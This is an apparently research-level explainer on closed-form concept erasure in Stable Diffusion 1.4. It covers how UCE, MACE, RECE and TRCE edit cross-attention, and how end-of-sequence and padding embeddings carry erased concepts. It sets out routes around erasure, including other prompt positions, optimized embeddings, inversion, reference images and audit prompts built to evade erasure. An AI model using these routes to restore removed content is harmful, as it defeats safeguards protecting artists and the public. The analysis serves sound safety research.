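# Can a Concept Still Be Generated After Cross-Attention Is Edited? Routes Around Concept Erasure in Image Generators

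## What does editing cross-attention change, and what does it leave alone?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates pictures from written descriptions. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned web images, so the models can draw much of what those collections contain, including things some people would rather they did not, such as new pictures in the style of a living painter. Concept erasure tries to remove one object, style or person from a model after training. Developers could instead clean the data and retrain, but that is expensive, and Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) add in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that the effect of cleaning is hard to predict. A filter on the output is easy to add, but it does little for a public model because anyone who runs the code can switch it off.

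Many erasure methods change the model's weights through further training. A closed-form edit changes them without training. The editor specifies what a few matrices should do, and a formula gives the matrices that come closest to doing it. These matrices are in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. The computation takes less than a minute, and afterwards prompts that name the erased concept mostly produce something else.

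That outcome could be suppression, where the concept no longer appears for the inputs tested but the model can still produce it, or removal, where the model can no longer produce the concept by any route that does not itself supply it. Telling them apart requires knowing which parts of the model the edit affects. The example here is Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. Many newer image generators have a different design, but most erasure studies, including some from 2025, use this model for their tests.

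### One prompt, from text to picture

A tokenizer splits the prompt "a photo of a puppy on grass" into seven tokens, one per word. It adds a start token before them and an end-of-sequence token after them, then fills the remaining 68 of the 77 positions with padding tokens. A text encoder turns these 77 tokens into 77 text embeddings, each a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had already trained to match images with captions. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, whose training notes also cover version 1.4, the model uses this encoder unchanged and passes on its non-pooled output, so the rest of the model receives all 77 vectors rather than a single summary of the sentence.

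Each position in the text encoder has access only to itself and the positions before it. The embedding for "puppy", the sixth token counting the start token, therefore also depends on "a photo of a" and would change if those words changed. Nothing comes before the start token, so its embedding is the same in every prompt, as *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The positions after "puppy", including padding, can also carry information about the puppy.

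Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image called the latent, which represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. To make a new picture, the program fills this grid with random numbers. The denoiser, a U-Net with about 860 million parameters, takes the noisy grid and the text embeddings and predicts the noise in the grid. A fixed rule subtracts some of the predicted noise, and the slightly cleaner grid goes back into the denoiser. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, runs this loop 30 times. A separate decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass, without using the prompt.

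*FreeCustom* (2024) counts 16 layers in the denoiser, each with a residual block, a self-attention module and a cross-attention module. The residual block consists mainly of convolutions, which combine each cell of the image grid with its neighbours. Self-attention combines image features from across the whole grid, so that a left ear can match a right ear. Cross-attention adds information from the text embeddings to the image features. The prompt enters the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 only through cross-attention, which is why editing methods target it.

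Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_k\,c,\quad V=W_v\,c.$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features that the denoiser has computed from it so far, $c$ for the text embeddings, and $d$ for the length of a key. The three $W$ matrices hold learned weights. For each cell of the grid, multiplying the cell's features by $W_q$ gives a query. Multiplying each of the 77 text embeddings by $W_k$ gives a key, and multiplying it by $W_v$ gives a value. The product of the query with each key is a score, and the softmax turns the 77 scores into weights that add up to one. The cell then receives the weighted average of the 77 values. Where a puppy's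 head is forming, the key for "puppy" scores high, so the value for "puppy" makes up a large share of that average. Roughly, a word's key determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and its value determines what the effect is.

The keys and values depend only on the prompt and the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, so they are the same at every denoising step. (Rombach and colleagues considered making the text encoding depend on the step too, but decided against it because it would be slower.) One change to the matrices therefore affects all 30 steps of every later image.

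### The edit as a least-squares problem

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues and the usual starting point for later closed-form work. It treats each cross-attention layer separately and solves the same problem twice, once for $W_k$ and once for $W_v$. With $W$ standing for either matrix, the problem in the form that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use is

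$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^{*}\rVert^2\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2\;+\;\lambda_2\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2 .$$

$W_{\text{old}}$ is the matrix before the edit and $W$ is the matrix after it. $E$ is the edit set, the embeddings that the editor wants to redirect. Each embedding $c_i$ in $E$ has a target $c_i^{*}$. For example, $c_i$ could be the embedding of "puppy" and $c_i^{*}$ the embedding of "cat". The sum over $E$ is the erase term, which is small when the output of $W$ for "puppy" is close to the output of $W_{\text{old}}$ for "cat". $P$ is a set of embeddings $c_j$ whose outputs should stay the same, and the sum over $P$ is the preserve term. The remaining term penalizes any change to the matrix by adding up the squared changes in its entries. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the preserve term and the penalty,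 respectively. Gong and colleagues set both to 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The expression is quadratic in $W$, so it has one minimum, and setting the derivative to zero finds it:

$$W\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{T}+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{T}+\lambda_2 I\Big)}_{A}=W_{\text{old}}\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{E}c_i^{*}c_i^{T}+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{T}+\lambda_2 I\Big)}_{B},\qquad W=W_{\text{old}}\,B\,A^{-1}.$$

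$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda_2 I$ makes $A$ invertible. Without this term, $A$ would be invertible only if $E$ and $P$ together contained at least 768 linearly independent embeddings. Gandikota and colleagues write their objective without the penalty and get the same effect by adding one preserve embedding along each axis of the embedding space.

To erase a painter, Gandikota and colleagues map the painter's name to a general word such as "art". To tone a concept down, they map it to the empty prompt. When a name has several tokens, as "Van Gogh" does, they align its last token with the last token of the target text. The equation for a painter therefore uses only one or two vectors, taken from particular positions in a short text, and no images.

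The method works well when the prompt simply asks for the erased object. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time from Stable Diffusion, generated 500 images per class, and had an image classifier look for the object. For English springers, a breed of dog, the classifier found the dog in 92.5 per cent of images from the original model and 0.2 per cent from the edited one. For churches the rate fell from 73.8 to 8.4 per cent. Garbage trucks had the worst result, at 14.8 per cent after editing. The average over all ten classes fell from 78.2 to 2.6 per cent. Accuracy on the nine classes left alone in each run did not drop (78.2 per cent before, 79.8 after), although the preserve set named none of them.

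### Two per cent of the denoiser

The edit changes two matrices in each of 16 layers, 32 in all. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) puts their combined size at 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same denoiser architecture as version 1.4. That is a little over 2 per cent of the denoiser's 860 million parameters. *LocoEdit*, a variant described in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), changes even fewer parameters because it updates only the layers and heads that contribute most to the concept.

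Work on adding concepts helps explain why editing such a small share of the parameters can be enough. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) reports on models that learned a new object from as few as four pictures. The cross-attention layers, including their query projections, made up only 5 per cent of the parameters but changed much more than the other layers during this training. This is good evidence that cross-attention is an efficient place to link a name to an appearance. It is weaker evidence about where a model stores the appearance of something it has seen in thousands of training images, which is what matters for erasure.

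The rest of the pipeline keeps its weights. The text encoder gives the same 77 embeddings for the puppy prompt as before. The query projections $W_q$ in the edited layers stay the same because they act on image features, not text. Self-attention has its own key and value matrices, which the edit does not change. *FreeCustom* cites several earlier studies in which the keys and values of self-attention controlled much of what a picture shows, while the queries governed its layout. Convolutions, normalization layers and the decoder also stay the same. The starting latent is an input rather than a parameter. It is normally random, but whoever runs the model can choose it.

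When the prompt contains "puppy", the edit affects the whole computation, including layers whose weights are unchanged. Once the first edited layer passes on a different value, every later layer works on different features, and the next denoising step starts from a different latent. The unedited layers respond to a cat because they receive cat-like features. The equation does not constrain how they would respond to puppy-like features from another source.

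Cross-attention edits are harder in larger models, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Novello and Tonello count 340 million key and value parameters in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 successor to earlier Stable Diffusion models. When they used UCE to erase Van Gogh's style from it, the CLIP score (a measure of how well an image fits a text) fell only from 33.81 to 33.56. Their own method, which also forces most entries of the matrices to zero, lowered it to 30.00. They attribute UCE's small effect to the number of parameters, because the penalty term spreads the edit over them as many tiny changes. That may be right, but Li and colleagues measured a similarly small effect on the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, where UCE lowered the score for Van Gogh from 28.75 to 28.10. The effect was much larger for the cartoon dog Snoopy, whose score fell from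 28.51 to 23.19, so style seems hard to erase at either size. Stable Diffusion XL also receives a pooled summary of the prompt by a separate path, so editing cross-attention doesn't change all the text information that reaches the model. Models with joint attention, in which text and image tokens form one sequence, have no separate cross-attention layer to edit.

### The empty prompt in every picture

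The loop described so far runs the denoiser once per step. In practice each step runs it twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combines the two predictions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the technique. During training they blank out the condition at random with some fixed probability, so that one network learns to denoise both with it and without it. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 that meant dropping the text 10 per cent of the time, according to CompVis. When the model generates, the two predictions combine as

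$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big),$$

where $\epsilon(z_t,c)$ is the predicted noise given the prompt, $\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)$ the predicted noise given the empty prompt, and $s$ the guidance scale. This is the notation of *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022); Ho and Salimans write the same thing with $w=s-1$. The difference in the brackets is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and $s$ exaggerates it. At the scale of 7.5 that Calvin University uses, the result is 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the empty one. A 30-step picture takes 60 runs of the denoiser, and half of them have no words in them.

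This has two consequences for an edit to cross-attention, and the first is a risk of damage. An empty prompt still fills 77 positions with a start token, an end-of-sequence token and padding, and all of their embeddings go through the edited $W_k$ and $W_v$. If the edit shifts their outputs, it shifts half of the computation behind every picture. Li and colleagues therefore require their own closed-form method to leave the outputs for the start token and the empty prompt exactly unchanged. In a test that erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, this condition alone lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance between original and edited images of four other painters' styles from 50.43 to 48.17 (lower means closer), without weakening the erasure. The gain is modest, and other parts of their method did more.

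The other consequence is that even a good edit does not target the model's ability to turn a noisy, half-visible puppy into a clear one. The empty-prompt branch can generate images without a prompt because it learned during training to clean up noisy pictures of all kinds, including dogs, without captions. A good edit leaves this branch alone, and the condition of Li and colleagues enforces this for its cross-attention outputs. The edit changes the pull of one prompt relative to the empty one. If the editor redirects "puppy" to the empty prompt, the puppy position exerts about the same pull as an empty one would, and the remaining words steer the picture.

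### What the equation covers

A special case shows how far the edit extends. Suppose the edit set holds a single embedding $c$, for "puppy", with the target $c^{*}$, for "cat", and the preserve set is empty. The solution above then gives, for any input $x$ whatever,

$$Wx=W_{\text{old}}\,x+\frac{c^{T}x}{\lVert c\rVert^{2}+\lambda_2}\;W_{\text{old}}\,(c^{*}-c).$$

The new output is the old output plus a shift, which is always a multiple of the same vector, the old output for "cat" minus the old output for "puppy". When $x=c$, the fraction is close to one if $\lambda_2$ is small compared with $\lVert c\rVert^2$, so the output for "puppy" becomes almost the same as the old output for "cat". The shift is half as large for an $x$ that overlaps half as much with $c$, and zero for an $x$ orthogonal to $c$. The vectors orthogonal to $c$ span 767 of the 768 dimensions of the embedding space.

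This explains the damage to neighbouring concepts, since the embeddings of other dogs, and of anything else that overlaps with "puppy", also move toward "cat". The preserve set is meant to limit this movement but cannot prevent it completely. Li and colleagues prove that the error on preserved concepts in a UCE-style objective has a lower bound above zero, and the errors accumulate with the number of edits. Gandikota and colleagues could erase 100 artists with little loss in general picture quality, but when they erased 500, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell to 21 from about 31 in the original model.

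The least-squares formula approximately fixes the output only for the embeddings in the edit set. For any other input, the output is whatever the formula gives. This includes "puppy" in the example prompt if the editor took the embedding from the word on its own, because "a photo of a" changes the word's embedding. The changed embedding is usually close enough to $c$ for most of the shift to apply, which is why the plain test looks so good. Other inputs may be much further from $c$. Distance alone does not show that any of them produces a puppy, since an unshifted output could belong to an unrelated concept such as a bicycle. Only experiments can settle this, and Gong and colleagues found inputs to UCE-edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that brought an erased concept back.

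The equation has no term for any other layer, including self-attention and the convolutions, or for the latent or the final picture. Even a perfect solution, with zero error on every embedding in $E$ and $P$, would leave about 98 per cent of the denoiser's weights unchanged.

The routes by which a concept might still reach the picture depend on what the edit changes and what it leaves alone. Two of these routes are inversion, which means finding a starting latent from which a model reproduces a given image, and image-prompt adapters, which are add-ons that let a text-to-image model take a picture as part of its prompt.

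| Possible route | Part of the model it uses | What the edit did to that part |
|---|---|---|
| Other positions in the same prompt, such as later words, the end-of-sequence token and padding tokens | $W_k$ and $W_v$, with text embeddings outside the edit set | Changed the matrices, without fixing the output for these inputs |
| Other wording, or an embedding found by optimization | $W_k$ and $W_v$, with inputs that need not resemble the erased name | Changed the matrices, without fixing the output for these inputs |
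| Image features that already resemble the concept | Self-attention, convolutions and query projections | Nothing |
| A chosen starting latent, for instance from inversion | The latent, then the whole denoiser | Nothing to the latent, and about 2 per cent of the denoiser's weights |
| A reference image | The adapter's own weights, or self-attention | Nothing |

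## Do other positions in the prompt still carry the concept?

An edit set may contain only one or two vectors for "puppy", so the concept could get past the edit through other positions in the prompt. How much information about "puppy" those positions carry depends on the text encoder.

### How the puppy gets into other embeddings

The text encoder begins with one vector per token, and at that stage the vector for "grass" contains nothing about a puppy. The vectors then pass through 12 layers of attention. These work like the cross-attention layers in the denoiser, except that the text supplies the queries as well as the keys and values. Leaving out some details, each layer changes the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ to

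$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,Vh_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ the key at position $j$, and $Vh_j$ the value. The sum stops at $i$, a restriction called a causal mask, so information moves only from left to right. After a layer or two, the vector for "grass" can contain a lot about the puppy, but the vector for "photo" never can because "photo" comes before "puppy" in the prompt.

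In "a photo of a puppy on grass", the 71 positions after "puppy" can carry the concept, but the five before it cannot. The 71 positions hold "on", "grass", the end-of-sequence token and 68 padding tokens. A different word order would change this number, but it would never be zero because the end-of-sequence token always follows the last word.

Mixing can also make an otherwise exact edit inexact. The method in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) changes $W_k$ and $W_v$ only in directions orthogonal to the embeddings it should preserve, which in theory leaves the outputs for those embeddings unchanged. In practice, the preserved concepts still shifted slightly. Mixing is a plausible reason, since the embeddings in a real prompt are not quite the same as those used in the calculation.

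The mask determines which positions could carry information about the puppy, but whether they do depends on how OpenAI trained CLIP. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) explains that the training compared each caption with its picture through a single vector, the embedding of the end-of-sequence token. This pushed the encoder to collect the meaning of the whole caption at that position and put no direct pressure on the other positions.

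Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads prompts by repeating the end-of-sequence token, so the puppy prompt ends with 69 copies of that token, each preceded by the whole sentence. The 69 embeddings are nearly identical. When Kim and No projected the embeddings of a prompt onto two dimensions, they saw three clusters: the start token, the words, and the end-of-sequence token together with all the padding.

### Drawing a puppy without the word's embedding

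In *MACE* (Mass Concept Erasure), a paper on erasing many concepts at once, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these later embeddings are enough to produce the concept. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the final end-of-sequence token, the model still drew a puppy. Their attention maps for other words in the prompt also highlighted the region where the concept appeared.

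This demonstration uses only a few pictures, so it does not establish how often this happens. The swap also replaced the embedding of "puppy" with one from a later position, which summarizes the whole sentence. The result shows that the model can draw the puppy without the word's own embedding, but not how much the other positions contribute without an extra copy of that summary.

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) tested this more cleanly in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, using prompts that mention something the user does not want. Given "a man without glasses", Stable Diffusion drew the glasses anyway. The average score from an object detector over 1,000 images was 0.819, compared with 0.122 for "a face without glasses". Zeroing only the text embedding of "glasses" left the glasses in the picture, and so did zeroing only the end-of-sequence and padding embeddings. Zeroing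 both removed the glasses but often changed other things in the picture too.

The concept is therefore carried in two places, the word itself and other positions in the prompt, and either one is enough to generate it. When researchers try to locate a concept in a model, removing it from one place and seeing no change does not show that the concept was absent there. An erasure edit that works perfectly on the word alone still leaves the concept in the other positions.

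Li, van de Weijer and colleagues also measured how much the 70 end-of-sequence and padding embeddings differ from one another for the prompt "White and black long coated puppy". They replaced the 70 vectors with approximations built from a few independent directions. With four directions the picture looked much like the original, and with nine it was almost the same (a structural similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical). Over 100 images, an average of about eight directions was enough. The 70 vectors therefore take up very little of the 768-dimensional embedding space, which makes it easier to redirect all of them with an edit.

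### How much weight the padding has in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Seventy near-copies of a vector add little information, but they do add weight. Suppose the 69 end-of-sequence and padding positions in the prompt about the puppy on grass had exactly the same key, and some cell of the image gave each of them the score $s_e$ and "puppy" the score $s_p$. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the weights would be in the ratio

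$$\frac{\text{weight on "puppy"}}{\text{weight on the other 69}}=\frac{e^{s_p}}{69\,e^{s_e}}.$$

If the other 69 positions had equal scores, "puppy" would need a score about 4.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 69) to match their combined weight. If an edit changed the value at "puppy" to a cat's, those positions would still add whatever information they held about the puppy.

Kim and No tested how much this matters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took 458 prompts for which the model reproduces a particular training image almost exactly, altered the embeddings in several ways, and generated images with 10 random seeds per prompt. They used a copy-detection score to compare each image with the one from the unaltered embeddings. Unrelated images score near 0, and Kim and No treat scores around 0.5 as close resemblance.

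| What Kim and No did to the embeddings | Copy-detection score |
|---|---|
| Zeroed the end-of-sequence token and all padding, keeping the words | 0.04 |
| Zeroed the words, keeping the end-of-sequence token and padding | 0.42 |
| Zeroed the end-of-sequence token only | 0.95 |
| Zeroed the padding only | 0.07 |
| Replaced every padding embedding with a copy of the end-of-sequence embedding | 0.85 |

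The end-of-sequence token and padding could mostly bring the memorized picture back on their own, but the words could not. The last two rows are the most informative about weight. Both keep the prompt's words and its end-of-sequence embedding intact, but the memorized picture was gone with a single copy of that embedding and returned with dozens of copies.

Zeroing an embedding removes its contribution, but it also dilutes the contributions of the remaining positions. A zeroed embedding has a key of zero and therefore a score of zero, to which the softmax still assigns some weight. Some of the drop to 0.07 may come from this dilution.

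In another experiment, Kim and No swapped embeddings between two prompts. Swapping only the end-of-sequence embedding had no visible effect. When they also swapped the padding embeddings, the picture changed to match the other prompt, even though the word embeddings were not swapped. They give examples but do not report how often this happens.

Memorized prompts are unusual because the model has one specific picture to reproduce. A copy-detection score mostly measures whether the output is that picture, and a concept can survive even if the picture is not reproduced. With the padding zeroed, the CLIP score was 0.29, the same as when Kim and No replaced every word and padding embedding with copies of the end-of-sequence embedding. Padding seemed to matter much less in their test of 1,500 ordinary prompts, where zeroing 70 per cent of it lowered the average CLIP score only from 0.35 to 0.34.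 This fits the glasses experiment and suggests that, for ordinary prompts, the words and the later positions carry overlapping information, so losing most of one has little effect.

### Models in which padding hardly matters

Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, studied padding in six other models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion for most of them. They encoded each prompt normally and, instead of using zeros, separately encoded a sequence of only padding tokens, which they call clean padding because no prompt has influenced it. They then built two mixtures. One kept the embeddings of the prompt's words and used clean padding everywhere else. The other kept the padding embeddings encoded with the prompt and replaced the word embeddings with clean padding.

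If the picture from the words alone is as good as the normal one, the model does not need the padding. If the picture from the padding alone still fits the prompt, the padding carries the prompt's content. An auditor needs both tests because of the redundancy in the glasses experiment.

The prompts came from eight categories of a public benchmark. Toker and colleagues had GPT-4o write new prompts in the same style, so that they would not be in the models' training data, and checked them by hand. Running each of the 500 resulting prompts with 10 random seeds gave 5,000 images for every mixture in every model.

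The models fell into two groups according to whether their developers had kept the text encoder frozen, leaving its weights unchanged while training the denoiser. Toker and colleagues measured the Kernel Inception Distance between the images from each mixture and the images from the full prompt (lower means more alike). In Stable Diffusion 2, which has a frozen encoder, the distance was 0.02 for the words alone and 31.09 for the padding alone, so nearly all of the prompt's effect on the image came from the words. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which also have frozen encoders, the distance was 0.01 for the words in both models, and 15.74 and 14.52 respectively for the padding, although their padding gains content later, during denoising. Toker and colleagues report no distance for Stable Diffusion XL, but they group it with Stable Diffusion 2 among the models that make no use of padding.

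The results were different for two models whose developers had trained the text encoder on image generation. These were LDM, an early latent diffusion model with a BERT encoder, and LLaMA-UNet, which combines the language model LLaMA with a U-Net. In LDM, the distance was 0.88 for the words alone and 4.53 for the padding alone, far lower than the 31.09 of Stable Diffusion 2. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding did better than the words, with a distance of 0.48 against 7.37.

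In LLaMA-UNet, the padding nearest the prompt carried the most content. Images generated from the first, second and third fifths of the padding had CLIP scores of 0.30, 0.23 and 0.17. Toker and colleagues suspect that the causal mask or positional encoding is responsible. When they scaled down the part of LLaMA's weights that had been trained for image generation, fewer padding positions carried content. This is fairly direct evidence that this training put the content there.

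In an appendix, Toker and colleagues tested the end-of-sequence token separately from padding. They replaced every other embedding with clean padding and generated images from Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL. The CLIP score was 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, against 0.33 for the full prompt, and 0.30 in Stable Diffusion XL, against 0.34. One embedding out of 77 was nearly enough to produce an image that fits the prompt. So even in models where padding is unimportant, a position to the right of the concept word can carry the concept.

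### Two kinds of padding

Kim and No say their findings contradict those of Toker and colleagues. I think that is only partly right, and that the two sets of findings differ mostly because of the token that fills the empty positions.

Kim and No point out that Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads prompts with the end-of-sequence token, whereas Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads them with an exclamation mark. The developers of version 2 switched to OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP whose tokenizer uses the exclamation mark as padding. In version 2.1's embeddings, the end-of-sequence token and the padding form separate clusters.

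Toker and colleagues did not test Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their results for Stable Diffusion 2 concern padding made of exclamation marks. The causal mask allows these tokens to carry information about the prompt, but CLIP's training did not push them to. Version 1.4 pads with the end-of-text token, the only token that CLIP's training turned into a summary of the prompt. Both sets of measurements can therefore be correct. However, the general explanation that a frozen encoder leaves the padding empty does not hold, since version 1.4 also has a frozen encoder.

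The puppy demonstration fits this account. Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the final end-of-sequence token is the last padding position, so they tested a padding embedding, though they did not call it one.

Stable Diffusion XL has two text encoders, and Clement notes in *different pad tokens across tokenizers results in errors*, a discussion post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that their tokenizers use different padding tokens. The finding that this model does not need its padding is therefore only partly about repeated end-of-sequence tokens. It suggests that ordinary prompts do not need these copies as long as the words and the original end-of-sequence embedding remain, much as with the 1,500 ordinary prompts on version 1.4.

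### Redirecting the words around the concept

Lu and colleagues responded to their own demonstration with an edit that leaves the concept word (such as "puppy") alone and redirects the other positions in the prompt.

1. Write prompts that contain the concept, such as "a photo of a puppy on grass".
2. Copy each prompt with the concept replaced by a broader category or a generic idea, such as "a photo of a dog on grass".
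3. Run both versions through the text encoder, and pair each co-existing word in the original with the same word in the copy. The embedding of "grass" after "puppy" gets the embedding of "grass" after "dog" as its partner.
4. Solve for matrices that give the puppy version of each word the output that the dog version had before.

With $f_i$ for the embedding of a co-existing word in the original prompt, $g_i$ for its partner, and $p_j$ for embeddings whose outputs should stay the same, the problem is

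$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{i}\lVert Wf_i-W_{\text{old}}\,g_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j}\lVert Wp_j-W_{\text{old}}\,p_j\rVert^2,$$

and its solution is

$$W=W_{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_i g_if_i^{T}+\lambda\sum_j p_jp_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_i f_if_i^{T}+\lambda\sum_j p_jp_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The choice of pairs is new, but the algebra is that of Unified Concept Editing without the penalty on the size of the change. The $p_j$ come by default from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and there are enough of them to span the embedding space, so the inverse exists.

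Because of the causal mask, the words to the left of the concept have identical embeddings in both prompts. For "a photo of a", the partner $g_i$ therefore equals $f_i$, and the equation's target is the old output. All of the redirection comes from positions to the right of the concept. A prompt that ends with the concept, such as "a photo of a puppy", has no ordinary words there, so the method can only work on it if the end-of-sequence and padding positions count as co-existing words. Lu and colleagues mention only words in their definition, but their demonstration makes little sense as a motivation unless those positions are included.

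Lu and colleagues deliberately set no new target for the keys and values of "puppy", because such words can also belong to concepts that should be kept. When they erased the actor Paul Walker, they wanted other people named Paul to be generated as before.

This leaves the word's own embedding as a carrier, and an ablation by Lu and colleagues shows how strong it is. They erased 100 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran a face recognizer on the generated images. The recognizer identified the celebrities in 96.48 per cent of images from the original model, and still did so in 67.79 per cent after the closed-form refinement alone, which clears the surrounding positions. Accuracy on 100 other celebrities, whom the edit should have preserved, fell from 93.88 to 85.05 per cent.

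The remaining step is therefore a training stage, which aims at the concept word. For each concept, Lu and colleagues generate eight images with the original model and use a segmentation tool to mark where the object or person is. They add noise to the images, run the refined model on them, and look at the attention maps for the concept's own tokens. With $A$ for such a map and $M$ for the marked region, the training minimizes

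$$\sum\lVert A\odot M\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the total squared attention that cells inside the region give to the concept word. The weights that change are small low-rank additions to $W_k$ and $W_v$, one set for each concept. Training concentrates on the later part of the denoising process, when a generic face is turning into a particular person. Another least-squares solution then merges the 100 sets into one pair of matrices per layer.

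With every part in place, the recognizer found the erased celebrities in 4.31 per cent of images and the preserved ones in 84.56 per cent. The merging matters a lot for the preserved celebrities. When Lu and colleagues instead added up the low-rank changes in a plain weighted sum, and did not concentrate the training on later steps, accuracy on preserved celebrities dropped to 32.16 per cent. The ablation shows that the closed-form refinement is not enough without training, but every row includes the refinement, so it does not show how well training would have done without it.

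Comparing MACE with Unified Concept Editing gives some indirect evidence. Lu and colleagues, who developed MACE, erased ten everyday object classes one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted it with "a photo of the" and the class name, and used CLIP to classify the images. On average, the erased class came back in 13.54 per cent of images after Unified Concept Editing and 8.49 per cent after MACE. Some classes account for almost all of this gap. Airplanes came back in 40.32 per cent of images after Unified Concept Editing and 9.06 per cent after MACE, while cats came back in 2.35 and 2.22 per cent. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute the whole airplane gap to the surrounding positions.

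### Aiming at the end-of-sequence token

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, isolate the effect of position more directly. They also compute a closed-form edit for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but include only the first end-of-sequence embedding of each prompt in the edit set. They wrote 300 prompts by combining 20 synonyms for the concept with 15 sentence templates, and paired each with a similar prompt about an opposite, harmless concept. The edit maps the end-of-sequence embedding of each concept prompt to that of its harmless counterpart.

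They tried to erase a category of unsafe images and measured how often a detector still found such content after redirecting different token positions. On 931 prompts from real users, the original model produced it 34.69 per cent of the time. Redirecting only the positions of the concept words lowered this to 22.8 per cent, and redirecting only the first end-of-sequence position lowered it to 5.05 per cent. On prompts constructed in earlier audits to get round erasure, the rates were about 70 per cent for the original model, 53.09 per cent with the concept words redirected, and 9.79 per cent with the end-of-sequence token redirected. General picture quality was about the same for both edits. Redirecting both kinds of position erased the content slightly less well than redirecting the end-of-sequence token alone.

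Part of this advantage comes from wording. Many of the user prompts suggest the content without naming it, so an edit to the concept words has nothing to act on. The end-of-sequence embedding reflects the meaning of the whole prompt, however the user phrased it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the end-of-sequence position matters, but it can't separate that position's contribution when the concept word is present from its contribution when the word is absent.

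Chen and colleagues leave the padding out because its embeddings carry similar information. This can work because an edit that redirects one embedding shifts near-copies of it almost as far, so redirecting the first end-of-sequence embedding also shifts most of the padding.

*STEDiff* (2026) reports that the similarity between the first end-of-sequence embedding and the padding embeddings after it falls much more sharply in complex prompts than in simple ones, apparently because later positions lose part of the context. An edit that covers the padding in "a photo of a puppy" may therefore cover less of the padding in a prompt with several subjects. But those later positions may also carry less of the puppy concept, so it is hard to say without an experiment whether the model would still generate a puppy.

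### Which positions the edits redirect

| Method | Embeddings in the edit set | Concept word's own embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing (Gandikota and colleagues) | Last token of the concept's name, aligned with the last token of the target text | Redirected |
| Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure, or RECE (Gong and colleagues) | The concept's embedding, plus new vectors computed from the edited matrices | Redirected |
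| MACE, closed-form stage (Lu and colleagues) | Co-existing words | No new target; the training stage deals with it |
| TRCE, closed-form stage (Chen and colleagues) | First end-of-sequence token of each prompt | No new target |

Gong and colleagues calculate each vector they add as the input that makes the edited matrices behave most like the original matrices did for the erased concept, so these vectors do not belong to any position of any prompt. Their equations don't specify which token positions supply the concept's embedding at the start. Chen and colleagues describe Unified Concept Editing, RECE and MACE as methods that map keyword embeddings to unrelated ones. That is inaccurate for the closed-form stage of MACE, because the keyword is the only thing this stage does not redirect.

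If the edit set for Unified Concept Editing held only the last token of the name, the end-of-sequence token and the padding in a prompt about a church would still describe a church. In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, those positions were enough to produce a concept by themselves. Yet Gandikota and colleagues reduced the average recovery rate for ten object classes to 2.6 per cent, so something must have changed the outputs at the later positions as well.

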